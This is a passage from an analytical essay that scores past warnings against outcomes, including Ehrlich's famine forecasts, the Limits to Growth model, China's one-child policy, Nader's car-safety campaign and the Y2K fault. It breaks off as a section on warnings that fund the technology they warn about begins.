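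Ehrlich also seems to have taken the idea of compulsion from India. He wrote that when an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause". The passage is damning about Ehrlich's judgement, but the minister had proposed compulsory sterilisation before Ehrlich endorsed it in print.

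The critic Steven Hayward makes a weaker charge in *Fatal Mis-Conception*. He accepts that the movement was under way before 1968 but argues that Ehrlich helped to push it "into overdrive". That could be true of American opinion, and an alarmed public may have made donors more willing to overlook abuses. Robert McNamara, head of the World Bank, welcomed India's drive by saying that the country was acting "at long last". But to show that the book influenced donors, someone would need evidence that McNamara or another donor would have objected if Ehrlich had not frightened the American public. Officials also had a different argument for population control. As an essay on Big Think explains, demographers mostly warned that rapid population growth would hold back poor countries' economies, while writers in Ehrlich's tradition warned that it would exhaust the planet. Johnson treated family planning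 as part of his war on poverty, and Indian planners treated it as part of economic development, so both were closer to the demographers.

### How the forecasts turned out

The first edition opens with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over", followed by forecasts specific enough to score.

| Forecast in 1968 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s | Famines killed four to five million | Wrong, at least forty times too high |
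| Nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate | The rate fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90 | Wrong direction |
| India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India's population went on to double, and food per person rose | Wrong |

The famine figure is the economist Stephen Devereux's estimate, which Smithsonian magazine describes as widely accepted. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so Ehrlich's forecast was at least forty times too high. War caused most of the famine deaths. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, a broader measure than famine. Over about forty years, that is 50 to 75 million a decade, still far below the forecast.

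Ehrlich wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs", so his opening claim can't be defended as conditional or self-defeating. If such programmes prevented the famines, he was wrong about that as well. Later editions extended the predicted period to include the 1980s. Ehrlich had also written that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He dropped this sentence from the 1971 edition after India's harvests improved.

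Most of the book's more lurid passages were scenarios that Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions", so they should not be scored as forecasts. He was less careful in 1970, when he told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years, meaning a complete breakdown of the planet's ability to support humanity. That forecast also failed, but it counts against Ehrlich's record rather than the book's.

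Ehrlich was right that hunger was widespread and that the population would keep growing. About one person in four was hungry in 1968. The population has since more than doubled, but the proportion who are hungry has fallen to about one in ten.

### What Ehrlich missed

Food production grew much faster than Ehrlich thought possible. Plant breeders in Mexico had developed short-stemmed wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, which let farmers use far more fertiliser. India imported about 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The new wheat was already growing in Indian fields when Ehrlich's book appeared, so if warnings of famine spurred these advances, they were earlier warnings than his.

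He also misjudged fertility. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined. The biologist Barry Commoner argued in *The Closing Circle* (1971) that people would choose to have fewer children as they became less poor, and Ehrlich fought him over this at a United Nations conference in Stockholm the next year. Stewart Brand, a former student of Ehrlich's who had taken his side, later decided that Commoner had been mostly right. Fertility fell in developing countries between 1950 and 2000 whether or not they received population aid, according to a summary of Connelly's book published by Catholic Exchange, a religious site hostile to population control. Connelly attributes the decline mostly to the education and emancipation of women. Manela finds this "a bit too neat", but the decline in countries without aid suggests that compulsion was unnecessary.

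The book's best-known scene shows how Ehrlich could mistake rapid migration to a city for overpopulation. He describes a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum in 1966 as the night he came to know "the feel of overpopulation". Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, while Paris had about 8 million. Delhi was growing quickly, mainly because the government was drawing rural workers to new factories faster than it could house or employ them, so a lower birth rate would have done little to relieve the crowding he saw.

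### The wager over five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay Simon.

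The same quantities of metal cost $1,003.93 ten years later, according to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). The price had hardly moved in cash terms, but prices in general had risen by about 58%, so a basket that kept up with inflation would have cost $1,580. The real price had therefore fallen by 36%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) gives the fall as $576 from a $1,000 basket, which makes it look much larger because it compares 1990 dollars with 1980 dollars. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly.

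The result of the bet depended heavily on the starting year, though opponents of environmental regulation often cite it as proof that resources are not running out. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%. The decade he bet on was one of the fifteen worst. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) also found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals carefully.

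That 61.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the periods overlap. A single boom in metal prices can produce several wins in a row for Ehrlich, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of those ten. The result also depends on how prices are measured. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* extended the data to 2019, priced the metals in hours of a manual worker's pay and found that Simon would have won 54.2% of the time. That shows metals became more affordable, but wages usually rise faster than prices, so Simon would win more easily on this measure than under the bet the two men signed.

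Long-run prices are better evidence than any ten-year bet. Our World in Data found that the five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, after inflation, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. This favours Simon. Metal prices don't test Ehrlich's famine forecast, however, so it is a little odd that he agreed to bet on them. Ehrlich was unmoved by losing. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is going well as he passes the tenth floor.

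### The Ehrlichs' defence and the verdicts of 2026

Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the book in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009). They called the scenarios their biggest tactical error and conceded that these had been "way off, especially in their timing", because they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. But they held that the book had drawn attention to the environment and to human numbers, and that its most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future. Their defence works for the scenarios but not for the opening forecast, which was not a scenario. The journalist Dan Gardner, who interviewed Paul Ehrlich for *Future Babble* (2010), also found him applying a double standard by claiming credit for the scenarios that resembled later events, such as global warming, while disowning the rest.

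Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and assessments of him remained divided. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) called him a "false prophet". Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, presented him as a crusader who believed scientists had a duty to speak out. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Michael Mann, Peter Gleick and John Holdren argued that his basic thesis had been "far more prescient than most" about threats to the climate, fresh water and wildlife as well as food.

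They have a point about the breadth of Ehrlich's concerns, and the damage to wildlife and the climate is real. But a thesis that broad can't be checked without a number or a date, and the forecasts that included both were badly wrong. Holdren is also not a neutral judge, since he helped Ehrlich choose the five metals.

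## Testing a computer forecast against later data: The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) based its warning on a computer model. The Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, industrialists and officials, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team told general readers that if trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline of both population and industry. Two years later the team published the model's equations, so other researchers can rerun it with different assumptions and compare the results with what happened. Nobody can rerun Ehrlich's famine forecast because he showed little of the working behind it.

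### How the model produces a collapse

The model, World3, simulates five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, pollution and a single stock of nonrenewable resources that represents every metal and fuel. About a hundred causal links connect them. The computer starts with values for 1900, calculates how each quantity changes the others, and repeats the calculation for each time step.

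Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later have children of their own. More factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build more factories. Population grows as long as births exceed deaths, and industry grows as long as new investment exceeds the wearing out of machinery.

Resource depletion eventually reverses the industrial loop. In a hypothetical example, 100 factories produce enough to build ten more each year while five wear out, so the stock grows by five. But as miners use up the rich ores, mining takes a larger share of what the factories make. Once only enough is left to build four new factories a year, the stock shrinks, so output falls the next year while the remaining ores get poorer.

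Delays then turn the slowdown into an overshoot. Farms depend on industry for fertiliser and pesticides, so food production falls too. Population keeps rising for a while because many people are young and families take a generation or two to change how many children they have. Finally, hunger and failing health services push up the death rate.

This happens in the "standard run", for which the modellers assumed that the way the world worked would not change greatly and that the resources available in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. When they doubled the resources, industry grew for longer, but pollution then rose so high that it helped cause a collapse anyway.

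### What the book forecast

A scenario describes what follows from a set of assumptions, while a forecast states what will happen. The Limits to Growth contains twelve scenarios, which can't all be forecasts. Meadows and colleagues compared themselves to someone who throws a ball into the air and knows it will fall, but not exactly when or where. They left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage readers from taking exact values from them.

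However, *The Limits to Growth* also said that without major change in the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is a conditional forecast with a deadline of about 2072, so the book did more than offer scenarios. The forecast is still open, and it may be hard to score because the authors didn't say how much change would count as major.

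Critics more often attack the book for predicting that resources would run out by 1990, a forecast it didn't make. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, traces this claim to a 1972 review and finds that the United Nations Environment Programme was still repeating it thirty years later. The claim seems to come from the book's table of mineral reserves, which gave three figures for each mineral.

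| Mineral | Years left at 1970 use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The second column of figures comes from a formula. If reserves would last *s* years at a constant rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they will last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. For copper, *s* was 36 and *r* was 0.046, which gives 21 years. The table therefore illustrates how growth shortens the life of any fixed stock. Immediately after it, Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual supplies would depend on much more, including ore grades, mining technology and substitutes.

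Reserves also grow with exploration, better technology and higher prices, because they include only the ore that miners have found and can extract at a profit. Miners have since dug up several times as much gold as the table listed, and gold has not run out.

The Limits to Growth itself contributed to the confusion. It said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current rate of growth, and it quoted a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by 2000 even at higher prices. That warning was wrong, since all three were cheap in 2000. The book also overestimated the population in 2000, giving 7 billion when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Its projection for carbon dioxide in 2000 was closer, at 380 parts per million compared with an actual figure of about 370.

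### Why a good fit before 2020 proves little

In 2008, Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, published the first full comparison of the scenarios with later data. He used three of the 1972 scenarios: the standard run, one with a broad range of new technology, and one in which people also chose smaller families and less industrial growth. The standard run fitted thirty years of data best. Turner reached the same conclusion in his 2012 and 2014 updates.

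Branderhorst, who now publishes as Gaya Herrington, repeated the exercise for a Harvard thesis that Turner supervised, so the check was not fully independent. She compared ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. For each variable she measured the gap between the scenario and the latest real value (allowing a 20% error), the gap between their rates of change (50%), and the average error over the whole period (20%). She then counted how often each scenario came closest, crediting ties to every scenario involved.

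| Scenario | Main assumptions | How it ends | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, with smaller families and limits on industrial output | No collapse | 3 |

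Herrington called the close overall fit "a testament to the accuracy of World3" in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). But all four scenarios fitted fairly well, including the one without a collapse. On human welfare, for example, business as usual was within 3% of the real figure and the stabilized world was within 1%. The scenarios had barely separated by 2019, so the data could do little to help choose between them. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), the journal version of the research, she acknowledges that they diverge much more after 2020 and that only one of her two best-fitting scenarios ends in collapse.

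The fit is also a weaker test of the 1972 forecast than it seems. The modellers had adjusted World3 in the early 1990s using two more decades of data, so Herrington's version had already been corrected for part of the period. She also did not compare it with a simple extrapolation of the old trends, which might have done about as well. The variables on which World3 departed from the trend are more revealing. In all four scenarios the death rate had started to rise, but the actual death rate had not. Actual food per person was higher than in any scenario.

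### Refitting the model

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to match the data. They selected 35 of its parameters, such as the initial stock of resources and the time pollution takes to have an effect. Their program varied one parameter at a time, kept the value that gave the smallest error against eight sets of real data, and went through the list repeatedly. This reduced the overall error by 18%, from 0.33 to 0.27.

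That is a modest gain for so many adjustable parameters, and the fit to human welfare got worse. Some of the fitted values were also strange. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. When an impossible value improves the fit, it is probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

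In the refitted model, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study, and the system collapses between 2024 and 2030 for lack of resources. Nebel and colleagues warned that the timing was unreliable and noted that the real data did not yet show a turning point. They did point to a fall in human welfare after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020, but the Covid-19 pandemic explains both changes, which reversed as it passed.

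Industrial output has kept rising since. Manufacturing worldwide grew by nearly 3% in 2024, according to EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026), and by 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazilian manufacturing drops 30 spots in global production ranking*. Both figures come from the United Nations agency whose data the refitting used. The *Industry Report December 2025* (2025) puts industrial production growth at 3% in the first eight months of 2025, above the ten-year average of 2.6%. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, found a further rise of 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026. S&P Global (2026) found that factory output grew in the second quarter at its fastest rate for five years and was still rising in July. Population is growing by less than 1% a year, so output per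 person has been rising too.

Industrial output therefore did not peak when the refitted model predicted. The predicted collapse could still happen by the end of 2030, though it would now have to begin while output is rising.

Warm (2026), a sympathiser, reran the refitted model in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* and found that it predicted a slump in output by 2025, which did not happen. He blamed data distorted by the pandemic, raised the initial stock of resources by about a fifth to match world car production, and got a later peak. This might be a real improvement, but anyone can postpone a failed forecast by adding resources, so the new date should count as a new forecast. The date in the original 1972 forecast is harder to score because the graphs were so vague. Warm puts the standard run's industrial peak at 2010, while Nebel and colleagues put it at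 roughly the present.

### Prices and invention

Economists objected that the modellers had left out how people respond to scarcity. When copper runs short, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to other materials, and miners and inventors have more to gain from finding new supplies. In 1973 William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, also complained that the equations were not based on real data. He was mainly criticizing an earlier model by Jay Forrester of MIT, from which the team developed World3. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex reran World3 with steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

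Forrester and two colleagues replied that they had used historical data to set the model's numbers, and that Nordhaus had judged single equations without the feedbacks around them. The charge about prices was only partly right. Meadows and colleagues had built a separate model of chromium in which its price rises, technology improves and buyers switch to other metals. Supplies lasted 125 years in that model, compared with 95 in the reserve table. The modellers answered the charge about invention by pointing to their scenarios with better technology, which still ended in decline.

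Much of the disagreement is about whether technology improves once or keeps improving. In the 1972 technology scenarios, the modellers cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their previous levels from 1975 and held them there. If output then grows by 3% a year, it quadruples in about 47 years, and total resource use and pollution return to where they were before the cut. The Sussex group assumed that improvements would compound as growth does, which almost guarantees that the model has no limit. The modellers could fairly answer that new technology costs money and takes time to spread, but they had no evidence that progress would stop.

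The economists have been right about metals so far, as the long-run prices of the five in Ehrlich's bet with Simon show. Their argument is weaker for pollution, because people in most of the world can release carbon dioxide without paying for the damage, so no rising price prompts them to stop. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's four authors, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He now expected pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to end growth. Growth ended for a different reason in the standard run, although the 1972 scenario with doubled resources had already ended in a pollution crisis.

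### Brussels and Washington

The book's clearest effect on a senior official was on Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch vice-president of the European Commission. He read a draft of the MIT report and wrote to the Commission's president about it on 9 February 1972, three weeks before publication. He proposed that Europe consume fewer material goods per person, give priority to food production, and plan for recycling and longer-lasting products. The letter names the report and builds on its diagnosis, so it establishes exposure, citation and adoption, at least by Mansholt.

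Mansholt became president of the Commission the following month, but his influence was still limited. Raymond Barre, the French economist responsible for economic policy, opposed the plan, and the French Communist leader Georges Marchais publicised the letter as an attack on workers' living standards. Mansholt left office in January 1973 without turning the plan into law. European leaders agreed in October 1972 to start an environmental programme, but the United Nations conference in Stockholm that summer and wider public concern are enough to explain that decision.

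President Carter ordered a government study in 1977 of how population, resources and the environment would change by the end of the century. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980) warned that if trends continued the world would be "more crowded, more polluted, less stable ecologically". It relied on federal agencies' forecasting models and discussed World3 only as one of several alternatives. *The Limits to Growth* had helped to make this kind of global study familiar, but Ehrlich's book and the 1973 oil crisis had drawn attention to the same problems, so the similarity between the two reports is weak evidence that the government adopted ideas from *The Limits to Growth*.

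The report had little effect on policy. Carter lost the election four months after it appeared, and the Reagan administration did not take up its recommendations. Julian Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn answered it in *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), which forecast a less crowded and less polluted world.

### Song Jian and the one-child policy

The most consequential decision that anyone has linked to the book is China's one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh gives the fullest account of this link in *Just One Child* (2008), which centres on Song Jian, an expert in missile guidance. Song worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. At a 1978 congress of control engineers in Helsinki, he learned that Europeans were applying control theory to population. Dutch engineers had taken up the problem amid the interest that the Club of Rome's work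 had aroused. Song also described his excitement at *A Blueprint for Survival* (1972), a British manifesto that drew on the MIT team's work and called for Britain's population to fall by about half.

Song's group in China used a narrower model than World3. It tracked the number of people of each age and treated the birth rate as the control, much as an engineer treats a missile's steering. The group calculated that if Chinese women kept having three children each, the population would exceed 4 billion by 2080. They judged the ideal population in a century's time to be 650 to 700 million, and reaching it required most couples to stop at one child very soon.

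The arithmetic was sound, but the projection of 4 billion assumed that fertility would stay constant for a century. Chinese fertility had just fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, under a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and smaller families. A projection based on that trend would have been far less frightening.

Greenhalgh argues that Song's work persuaded China's leaders to choose a one-child rule for nearly everyone over gentler proposals, such as two children born several years apart. Leaders trusted military scientists, who had computers and prestige, and the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged the social sciences. Song's projections reached senior officials early in 1980. That September the Communist Party published an open letter urging its members to have only one child. The timing and the use of century-long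 projections to argue for the policy both fit her account.

But the leadership had begun moving towards a one-child policy before it saw Song's figures. In October 1978 it endorsed the slogan that one child was best and two the most a couple should have. In 1979 provinces were rewarding parents who stopped at one, and Vice-Premier Chen Muhua publicly called for population growth to end by 2000. Deng Xiaoping also wanted a large rise in income per person by the end of the century, which was easier to achieve with fewer people. China would therefore almost certainly have pressed couples to have fewer children without Song. He may have turned a strong preference for one child into a rule with few exceptions. That change mattered a great deal to the people who lived under the rule, and doctors sterilised about 20 million of them in 1983 alone.

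The case that the book itself led to the strict rule is weaker, because it also requires that Song would not have taken up population modelling without *The Limits to Growth*. He might have done so anyway, since engineers were already looking for social problems to which they could apply control theory, and Forrester had published his own world model in 1971. Even if there was a 50% chance that the rule depended on Song, and a 50% chance that his interest in population depended on the book, the chance that the rule depended on the book would be only 25%. Both 50% figures are guesses, and the second is probably too high.

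## Judging a warning that people acted on: car safety and the year 2000 computer fault

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, either the danger was exaggerated or the action prevented the disaster. The outcome alone can't show which. Some countries, firms or products usually go without the precaution, and comparing them with those that took it sometimes can. If the danger was real, the ones without it should do worse. If they do just as well, the precaution was probably unnecessary, unless they faced less danger or other people's precautions protected them too. It also helps to check the author's best-known example, because an author can be right about a danger in general but wrong about the case that persuaded readers.

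### Nader, General Motors and Congress

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused American carmakers of selling cars they knew how to make safer. The industry mostly blamed crashes on drivers and roads. Nader replied that drivers would always make mistakes and that better design could keep them alive when they did.

Abraham Ribicoff, the senator who had held the pesticide hearings, opened hearings on traffic safety on 22 March 1965, eight months before the book came out. Nader was helping Ribicoff's subcommittee as an unpaid consultant, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Nader had been making the book's argument since a 1959 magazine article (Weingroff, *A Moment in Time*, 2021), so Ribicoff could have learned it from him without the book.

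President Johnson sent Congress a car safety bill on 2 March 1966. A week later, General Motors admitted that it had ordered an investigation of Nader. Private detectives had been asking his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic. On 22 March the company's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing. The book had been selling steadily, and then became a bestseller. The House passed the final bill by 365 votes to 0 in August, and Johnson signed it on 9 September, along with a law on state road safety programmes.

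Since Johnson's bill came before the scandal, Congress would probably have passed some car safety law anyway. The scandal better explains how strict the law was. Johnson had asked for permission to set safety standards, and the final law made setting them mandatory. Ribicoff wanted that change, and Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported that other members of Congress also found the bill too weak, so some tightening was likely. But the trade paper *Automotive News* called the result much stronger than anyone could have imagined fifteen months earlier. By Weingroff's account, when Ribicoff's staff director learned in February that two men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told Ribicoff that a strong safety bill had just been passed, though Congress had not yet voted.

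The book may have caused the scandal, though. Shortly before it was published, General Motors hired the lawyer who arranged the investigation. The company said it only wanted to know whether Nader was working for people suing it over the Corvair, a reason that would have applied without the book. But one of the detectives had recorded the lawyer explaining that the company wanted something on Nader "to shut him up". Nader was also advising the Senate, so the company had another reason to want him quiet. On balance, the book probably did make the law stricter, mostly by provoking General Motors.

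### The Corvair

The first chapter of *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacks the Chevrolet Corvair, a small General Motors car with its engine at the back. Nader wrote that the rear of the 1960 to 1963 models could suddenly break away in a turn and roll the car over. By 1966, the company faced at least 130 lawsuits over the design, and Corvair sales had fallen to half the previous year's level, partly because of the publicity, according to Time.

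The new law led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which tested the Corvair in 1971 after Nader demanded action. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) compares a 1963 Corvair with a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a later Corvair. In a gentle turn, the 1963 Corvair tended to run wide, as most cars do. When the sideways force reached 0.4 to 0.5 times the force of gravity, it began to turn more tightly than the driver was steering. It went out of control at 0.6, about the same as ordinary American cars. General Motors research suggested that drivers swerving around an obstacle rarely go above 0.3. In the tests, the Volkswagen and the Renault tipped onto the props that stopped them from rolling over, but the 1963 Corvair never did.

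NHTSA concluded that the Corvair was no more likely than comparable cars to roll over or go out of control. The accident records were less clear, because one study found that Corvairs rolled over more often than other cars and another found that they rolled over slightly less often.

The tests also had a flaw. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* points out that the engineers loaded every car to its maximum weight, which pushed the body down and the wheels more upright. In a lightly loaded Corvair, the tops of the rear wheels leaned outwards. In a hard turn, the outer wheel could tuck under the car and lift it, which reduced the tyre's grip. The racing driver Jerry Titus had reported sudden breakaways in 1960 and found he could cure them by putting about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver's seat. An associate of Nader's had asked the agency to add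 tests with the cars fully loaded, but the agency ran only those tests.

Nader's claim that the Corvair was unusually dangerous is therefore unproven. The tests are evidence against the claim when the car is full, but they provide little evidence about a driver travelling alone. His wider claim, that safer design would save many lives, doesn't depend on whether he was right about the Corvair.

### Whether safer cars saved lives

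In 1966, about 5.5 people died in traffic crashes for every 100 million miles Americans drove. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which is 80% lower. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, credits the 1966 laws with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. That is roughly the number one gets by assuming that, without the laws, the 1966 death rate would have lasted for half a century.

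But the rate had been falling long before the law. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average decline at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. At that pace, a rate of 5.5 in 1966 would have reached about 0.9 by 2025, slightly lower than the real figure. The law may still have helped, because the old trend might not have continued without it. The death rate had risen from about 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966.

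A better estimate adds up the effects of individual devices such as seat belts, airbags and stronger doors. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimate that safety equipment saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They attribute 552,174 of these, or 64%, to federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000. The smaller number is the better estimate of what regulation achieved, though some manufacturers may have fitted equipment early because they expected a rule.

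These estimates can also be used to check claims about disasters averted. Johnson warned in March 1966 that 100,000 people would die on the roads in 1975 unless something was done. That figure was almost certainly far too high. About 44,500 people died that year. Since Congress had acted, the forecast would normally get no score, but Simons and colleagues estimate that safety equipment saved only 3,051 lives in 1975, and adding them back gives fewer than 48,000 deaths. Fuel shortages and lower speed limits had also cut deaths since 1973, but even in 1972, the worst year on record, fewer than 55,000 people died.

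### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by taking more risks. If a device halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but the driver then has twice as many crashes, the driver is no safer and pedestrians are in more danger. Peltzman compared actual road deaths with the number projected from earlier trends. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

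Later studies of ordinary traffic mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took somewhat more risks, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting.

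The best evidence for Peltzman comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety improvements between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged because drivers became more reckless. In the American NASCAR series, compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased accidents per race, according to research quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. But racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to drive faster when they are better protected, so these results probably overstate how much commuters do the same.

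Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect on ordinary roads. Maheshri and Winston argue that most safety research can't measure it, because it relies on police records, which include only drivers who crashed. If drivers with airbags crash more often, a study of crashes alone will miss the extra danger and overstate how well airbags work. The official estimate of lives saved may therefore be too high.

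Drivers probably didn't cancel out the whole benefit, though. If they had, pedestrian deaths should have risen as cars became safer for the people inside. Between 1975 and 2009, American pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,500 a year to about 4,100, even though people drove more than twice as many miles. People may have walked less, and pedestrian deaths have risen since, but the long fall is hard to explain if drivers offset the whole benefit. Nader's general warning was probably right.

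### The year 2000 fault

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Some systems failed before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

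In *Time Bomb 2000* (1998), the software engineer Edward Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer told readers how the fault might affect their jobs, electricity, food and bank accounts, and how to cope with failures lasting a few days, a month, a year or ten years. The book was a bestseller, but it came too late to have started the repairs. The computer engineer Peter de Jager had published the article "Doomsday 2000" in 1993 and testified to Congress in 1996. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, by then a senator, urged President Clinton to act that July, and by early 1997 federal agencies were already planning to spend more than $2 billion. The book more likely influenced households that stocked up on food and cash.

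The Yourdons didn't say how likely each length of failure was, so those scenarios can't be scored. But in a 1999 essay, Edward Yourdon forecast a year of disruptions and a decade of depression. The American economy instead grew by about 4% in 2000.

By rough estimates, governments and businesses spent $300 billion worldwide on the year 2000 fault, including $100 billion in the United States. Some of the money paid for new computers that people would soon have bought anyway. The failures that followed were mostly small. An American ground station could not process pictures from spy satellites for several hours, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as a hundred years late.

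### What the comparison can settle

People who think the year 2000 warning was a false alarm point to the countries, schools and firms that prepared little. Italy started late and spent far less than the United States, yet it had no serious breakdowns. Only 28% of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, yet schools stayed open. About 1.5 million small American firms reportedly did nothing to prepare. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the Small Business Administration received around 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number.

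People who worked on the repairs answer that these groups faced less danger and benefited from others' work. A small shop mostly used recent, mass-produced software, which the manufacturer had often already corrected, and could enter the right date by hand if something went wrong. A large bank ran millions of lines of its own code, some of it decades old. Countries that started late could use methods and corrected software that others had paid for. They also relied less on computers, although this is a weak explanation for Italy, a rich country with large banks and a national railway.

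The comparison is strong evidence against the more extreme forecasts. If late and patchy repairs caused blackouts lasting months, some would have happened in Italy or the other countries that prepared little. But the comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because every country with large computer systems fixed at least some of the important ones. The danger was real, but the Yourdons' longer scenarios greatly exaggerated what a partly repaired world faced.

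The comparison also suggests that much of the later spending achieved little. The economist John Quiggin has argued that organisations should have repaired their vital systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed. That would have been cheaper, but it works only if someone notices the failure. From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error until May.

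## When a warning brings money to the technology: nanotechnology and engineered germs

A warning about a technology can bring money to it. A legislator who hears that a machine could remake the world or destroy it may decide that their own country should build it first. Some people say that AI warnings helped to create AI companies in much this way. An author can therefore get a law, a budget and a mention in the hearings without getting what the book asked for. Researchers can check for this by comparing the author's requests with both the text of the law and the budget, because a law can mention an idea that officials never fund.

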